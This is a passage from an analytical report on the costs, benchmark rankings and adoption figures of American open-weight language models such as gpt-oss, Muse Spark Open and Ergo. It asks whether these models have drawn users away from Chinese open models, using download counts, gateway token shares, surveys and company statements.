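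That result depends on processing 30 million tokens a day, or 900 million a month, which Knoop and Holtmann call a moderate volume. Pan and colleagues considered anything above 50 million a month extreme and expected small firms to use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million a month, a payback period of four months would become 30 years, and the card would be obsolete long before then. Knoop and Holtmann also left out staff costs, which matter more to a firm that depends on the system than to a hobbyist.

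At very high volumes, the savings are large enough to outweigh these objections. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that runs on a self-hosted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Running the assistant through a closed model's API would cost roughly $6 million a year at list prices, while the hardware for self-hosting costs about $200,000. The estimate excludes staff, but the difference would pay for 23 engineers at $250,000 each. Not all of the saving comes from self-hosting, because a large customer could negotiate a lower API price, and a hosting company could offer the same Qwen model for less than the closed model costs.

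### Why fewer open models reach production

Calculations like these leave out the difficulty of keeping a system running. In May 2026, SlashData, a research company, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in live use, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

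High infrastructure or computing cost was the most common complaint about open models, named by 27% of the 1,411 developers who answered that question. Security, privacy or compliance came next at 26%, followed by maintenance at 24% and deployment complexity at 23%. Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough.

Cost does not seem to drive developers away from open models, however. Mozilla compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them, and the two groups named cost about equally often. Those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. Developers may expect to pay for hardware but underestimate the work of maintaining it.

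SlashData also found that company size made little difference to whether developers had open models in production. Among professional developers, the share with closed models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share with open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise alone don't solve the problem, and open models need better tools for hosting and updates. Álvaro Ruiz Cubero of SlashData, quoted by Mozilla, blames "missing infrastructure".

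That is plausible, but large companies may prefer closed models in production because they can negotiate support and security terms with the provider. The published figures also don't separate developers who run open models themselves from those who use a host, so the 12-point gap can't show how much of the difficulty comes from self-hosting.

### Who saves money

Millward cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of senior executives said AI spending had significantly exceeded their expectations or budgets, by 24% on average. For most companies looking for savings, the easiest option is to move routine work to a cheap hosted model, open or closed, without buying hardware.

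Self-hosting saves money for companies with a large, steady flow of work that a small or medium-sized model can do. It can also suit work that can wait, such as classifying a day's emails overnight, because the company can rent a GPU for an hour and keep it fully busy. A person who already owns a suitable laptop can run gpt-oss-20b for little more than the price of electricity. Presidio, an American IT company, is testing a similar approach by giving more powerful laptops to about 50 of the engineers who use the most tokens.

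A company that runs Ergo or Muse Spark Open on its own servers will probably pay more than a host would charge, unless it has thousands of heavy users. A small bank or clinic that needs a GPU available all day for occasional requests will probably pay more too. Either may still consider the privacy worth the price. Gupta reports a Futurum survey in which 42% of businesses had open-weight models in production, mostly for routine work, where low cost matters, and sensitive work, where control matters.

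## Have these releases won users from Chinese models?

These releases have probably won few users from Chinese models so far. People downloaded gpt-oss in very large numbers, but Chinese models' lead in overall use kept growing after its release. No published figures show how many users chose it over a Chinese model. Muse Spark Open and Ergo are too recent to judge. Each of the three American releases also competed with a Chinese open-weight model that scored higher on most tests.

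### How gpt-oss ranked in August 2025

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines its results into a single index. Its *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), published the day after the release, gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 58, compared with 59 for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 64 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The results supported OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss-120b came near o4-mini, though it scored lower than o4-mini.

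The Chinese models needed far more memory, so gpt-oss was the best model that could run on a single H100 GPU. That gave companies with one such GPU a good reason to choose it, though those with a full server could do better with Qwen.

Another independent test put gpt-oss much lower. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open-weight models on ten benchmarks, and gpt-oss-120b came last with an average of 64.8. Qwen3 235B averaged 85.2, and a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers averaged 82.4.

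These results probably understate what gpt-oss can do. Bi and colleagues generally limited answers to 2,000 tokens, but in OpenAI's tests gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 per problem on a mathematics contest, so the limit may have cut off some answers before the model finished reasoning. The smaller gpt-oss model also beat the larger one on all ten benchmarks by two or three points, which suggests a problem with the set-up. The published scores average the team's own results with other people's, so they don't show exactly what the team measured. On a set of Chinese exam questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 42 and Qwen3 scored 89. This weak result is easier to believe, because OpenAI had also found gpt-oss weaker than its closed models across languages.

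### Where Muse Spark Open and Ergo rank

The fullest comparison of the newer models comes from Amazon, which published it with Ergo. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, including those on rivals' models, but took some scores from independent leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Who ran it | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM 5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | Amazon | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 |
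| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Amazon | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 42.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Amazon | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | Independent | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Briefcase-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | Independent | 1672 | 1615 | 1498 | 1347 | 1281 | 976 |

Amazon reported results on 12 benchmarks. Among the open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on eight and Ergo on four, but three of those four were Amazon's private tests. Ergo beat Z.ai's GLM 5.3 on 11 of the 12. GLM 5.3, released in August, beat Muse Spark Open on all 12.

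Amazon had an interest in these results, but the two independently run benchmarks in the table both give the same ranking of the six models, with Kimi first and Ergo second. Ergo benefits more from Amazon's choice of rivals, which left out DeepSeek's models and GLM 5.5. In October, GLM 5.5 was already ahead of Muse Spark Open on another index.

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. If Amazon's figures are right, Ergo became the most capable seven weeks later.

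Models can also be compared by how long ago a closed model reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that a closed model on public sale had first reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, putting it 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

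By this measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. But the measure exaggerates small differences in score, because closed models improve in jumps. Kimi scores only 14 points higher than Ergo, but closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's score to Kimi's. The lag behind closed models also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January 2026.

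### Beam and Mistral Large 4

Two other Western companies are competing for the same customers. The American start-up Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October 2026, and the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 a day later. Both compared their models mainly with Chinese ones.

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports Reflection's claim that Beam matched GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computing. Reflection called this comparison approximate and conceded that Kimi K3 was more capable. Its own figures gave Beam 44.4 on a version of DeepSWE, against 44.0 for GLM-5.2, 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (褚, 2026, *海外开源模型重新提速*). Beam had therefore caught up with a Chinese model from June, which Z.ai had already replaced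 in August.

Scores from different companies should not be combined. For example, GLM-5.3 got 61.0 on DeepSWE in Reflection's comparison and 69.5 in Amazon's, perhaps because the companies used different versions or settings.

Mistral Large 4 is closer in size to Ergo, with 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Mistral trained it in Europe on about 3,800 Nvidia processors. In a blind test that Mistral ran with Surge AI, professional reviewers gave the model's code an average of 3.74, slightly above GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59) but below Anthropic's Opus 5 (4.22). But it scored below Kimi K3 on Mistral's own index of coding agents. It beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on all 12 of Amazon's benchmarks, so the scores give a European company that wants a large Western model little reason to choose Meta's.

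Each additional Western model also makes it harder to tell whether a new release is drawing users from Chinese models. If a bank adopts Amazon's Ergo when it would otherwise have used Mistral Large 4, Amazon gains a user without taking one from a Chinese developer.

### What each measure of use counts

Most figures on the popularity of open-weight models come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. It counts a download each time someone's software requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that download counts can differ greatly from actual use. A company may download a model once, copy it to a thousand servers and use it to answer millions of questions a day, while a programmer's automated test may download the same small model every night and never use its answers. Small models dominate the totals partly because of such automated downloads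 and partly because more people can run them.

Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway give a better idea of how much models are used, because they count the tokens each model processes. But their counts exclude models that companies run on their own servers, which open weights make possible, and customers who go directly to a developer or cloud company.

Fine-tuned versions show which models people build on. Researchers can count these versions on Hugging Face, where people who publish one can identify the original model. But companies seldom publish the versions they train on private data, so the count represents hobbyists, researchers and start-ups better than it does banks.

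Surveys can reach private users, but they usually measure how many people use models rather than how much they use them. In Mozilla's survey with SlashData, 79% of developers used open models. That figure covers models from every country, and a developer who occasionally experiments with a model counts as much as someone who runs a business on it.

### How popular Chinese models are

Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in the previous year, the largest share of any country. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

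Other counts give very different shares. The Decoder reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States among popular new models in 2025. *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals* (Shah, 2025) gives 17.1% and 15.8%. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 leading language models, counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026, or about 56% and 35% of the total. Much of the difference depends on which models the researchers include. Hugging Face says that about half of all downloads on its site are of models by individuals or groups with no clear home country. China leads in every count, but a figure such as 41% is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

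On OpenRouter, Chinese models are further ahead. Mozilla found from OpenRouter's August 2026 rankings that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens had open weights, and that Chinese companies had made seven of those eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month as the developer receiving the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks.

Vercel's figures need the most care. The share of its traffic going to open-weight models rose from under 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to 褚. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) also gives the 56% figure. Vercel's own reports put the share at 11% in April and 29% in June (*Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026), and at 36% in July (*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). By October it had passed 70%, according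 to heise online (2026).

But according to the notes to its July figures, Vercel counts only four companies as open-weight developers, all of them Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The 36% therefore excludes OpenAI's gpt-oss. If Vercel kept the same rule in August, the 56% excludes it too, and the increase that people cite as a success for open weights came from those four companies.

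Chinese models seem to have gained mostly at the expense of closed models. In July, Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7%, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. The Chinese companies have gained much less in revenue than in usage. Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens in August but accounted for 14% of estimated spending, so the average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model.

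Companies that use Databricks, mostly larger businesses, started using open-weight models later. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that these models' share of tokens on the platform rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

### What happened to gpt-oss

gpt-oss is one of the most downloaded open-weight releases ever. Lambert and Brand counted 68.3 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 37.8 million of gpt-oss-120b by 23 May 2026, and each model led its size class. gpt-oss-120b had nearly twice as many downloads as the five Chinese models in its class's top ten combined, even though at least one of them, Qwen3 235B, had come out earlier.

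Interest in gpt-oss-120b also lasted. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model in its size class, the same number of days after release. Gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads after a week and 20 times as many after 180 days. Automated tests inflate its download count less than they do for tiny models, because few programmers would download a 65-gigabyte file just to check that their software works.

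Gpt-oss did much less well as a base for other models. In February 2026, 70% of new fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models and 4% on European ones. That leaves about 26% for American models. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each took roughly 10 points of that, and gpt-oss shared only about 5% with all other American models. Many people evidently ran gpt-oss unmodified. That suits a company that wants a private assistant, but it produces fewer of the adapters and specialised versions that keep developers using a model family.

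The share of routed traffic that goes to gpt-oss also appears small. Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens that OpenRouter's ten leading open models handled in January 2026, so gpt-oss had at most about 27% of those tokens. By August, at most one open-weight model in OpenRouter's overall top ten came from outside China.

Age is part of the reason. Developers who use gateways switch models quickly because they often need to change only one line of code. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel have a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. OpenAI has apparently not replaced gpt-oss in 16 months. When Amazon chose open-weight models to compare with Ergo in December 2026, it left gpt-oss out.

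OpenAI's closed models also compete with gpt-oss. In July, 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on Vercel went to GPT-5-Nano, a cheap closed model. It may work as well as gpt-oss for customers who want a cheap OpenAI model and don't mind using an API.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before gpt-oss came out. According to Lambert and Brand, the Chinese lead then grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million by March 2026. The gpt-oss release did not reverse the trend, but it may have slowed it.

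The possible effect on total downloads was small. OpenAI's open models had about 79 million downloads by March. If all of those had otherwise gone to Chinese models, China's share of the total would have been about 60% instead of 56%. That difference of about four percentage points is the most gpt-oss could have taken, assuming its release did not also affect downloads of other models. The real figure must be lower, because some of its users would have chosen Llama, Gemma or a closed model.

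The choice of dates can also change the answer. In June 2025, DeepSeek's two main models alone processed up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, and in January 2026 all Chinese models processed 72.7%. Someone could cite these figures as evidence that gpt-oss had reduced China's share, but a comparison that ended a month or two earlier might look quite different, because a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December had reached 27.2% by January.

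It is hard to tell whether gpt-oss took users from Chinese models because too much else changed at the same time. Meta's share of the same traffic had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, and Chinese companies kept publishing new models. A better test would compare size classes. If gpt-oss took users from Qwen, Qwen's downloads should have grown more slowly among models of 10 to 50 billion parameters, where gpt-oss-20b competes, than among models of 1 to 5 billion, where OpenAI published nothing. Even that would not be conclusive, because Alibaba may have favoured one size class in its own releases.

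### Companies that explained their choice

Few companies have said publicly why they picked one open-weight model over another, and the best-known American companies to do so picked Chinese models. In October 2025, two months after gpt-oss came out, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent and called the model very good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Anysphere acknowledged that it had built Composer 2, a coding model for its Cursor software, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, an Anysphere co-founder, said Kimi was the strongest base model the company evaluated.

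Both companies wanted a good model to build a product on, rather than one for private use on their own premises. Judging by the number of fine-tuned versions, this is where gpt-oss is weakest. The House committees that investigated Chinese models later asked both companies for documents, so political pressure may still change their decisions, even though price and quality did not.

Orange, Snowflake and AI Sweden worked with gpt-oss before its launch, but OpenAI did not say that any of them had switched to it from a Chinese model.

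褚 writes that Reflection first planned to build coding agents on other companies' open models, expecting Western developers to keep publishing good ones. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and no Western equivalent followed, Reflection decided to train its own. It kept that plan when OpenAI published gpt-oss.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that open models could handle about 99% of the business uses his company sees. Mensch has a commercial interest in this claim because Mistral sells open models. But if he is roughly right, American open-weight models could win more users from closed models, including OpenAI's, than from Chinese models.

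### How Chinese developers responded

Several Chinese companies raised prices in 2026, though they might have cut them if they had felt threatened by American open-weight models. DeepSeek raised its output prices sharply on 16 August, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in list prices for an open model. In July, customers on Vercel used Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 heavily, even though they paid more than 11 times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. The open-weight share of Vercel's traffic kept rising after DeepSeek's increase.

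Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, said that Chinese developers had made little money until recently, but that their models were now good enough for customers to pay for. The higher Chinese prices fit that explanation, and they also give American developers an opening, because Ergo's price matters more when the Chinese alternatives are no longer nearly free.

Chinese companies were already releasing models quickly before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists five important Chinese releases between January and July 2025, then gpt-oss, then four more Chinese releases between February and August 2026. The list is selective, but nothing in it suggests that gpt-oss made Chinese companies release models faster. Hugging Face links the surge in Chinese releases to DeepSeek's R1. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than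 100 models and other items in 2025.

By 2026 Chinese developers were competing with one another at least as much as with American developers. Alibaba previewed its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 within days of Kimi K3's launch, according to Tunguz.

Alibaba has also put a strong model where gpt-oss had its main advantage. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that this model came within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. With 27 billion parameters, it needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a company that bought an 80-gigabyte GPU for gpt-oss-120b can run it on the same hardware. (Its score of 52 can't be compared with the 58 that gpt-oss got in 2025, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests since.)

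Chinese developers keep some of their models closed. Alibaba did so with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, before gpt-oss was released, and with Qwen3-Max that September, after it. If more Chinese companies closed their best models, or Beijing restricted access from abroad, Ergo could become the best model available for download without improving. Users would then move to American models, but not because of competition from OpenAI, Meta or Amazon.

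### What would show a shift

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, too recently for there to be useful evidence of adoption. Muse Spark Open had been out for only seven weeks by then. Seven API platforms offered it on the first day, but that doesn't show how many people used it.

The first useful figures for Ergo should come in January. GLM-5, a Chinese model in the same size class, had 20 times as many downloads after 30 days as the tenth-ranked model had at the same age. Coming close to that would be a strong start for Ergo, though many people who download such a large model may only be trying it out.

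Records of individual customers would be much better evidence. Vercel or Amazon could take the customers who used Kimi or GLM in November and measure how much of that work had moved to Ergo by March. They would have to compare this with ordinary turnover, since three-quarters of the larger teams on Vercel changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. They should also separate out government contractors and others who cannot use Chinese models, since Amazon may gain valuable business from those customers without taking any from Moonshot.

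Researchers could survey companies that run models themselves, asking which model Ergo or Muse Spark Open replaced and what they would have used if neither had existed. They could also count new fine-tuned versions. If the share based on American models rose well above the 26% of February 2026 and stayed there after the next big Chinese release, it would show that developers kept building on American models beyond the few weeks in which a new model attracts attention.
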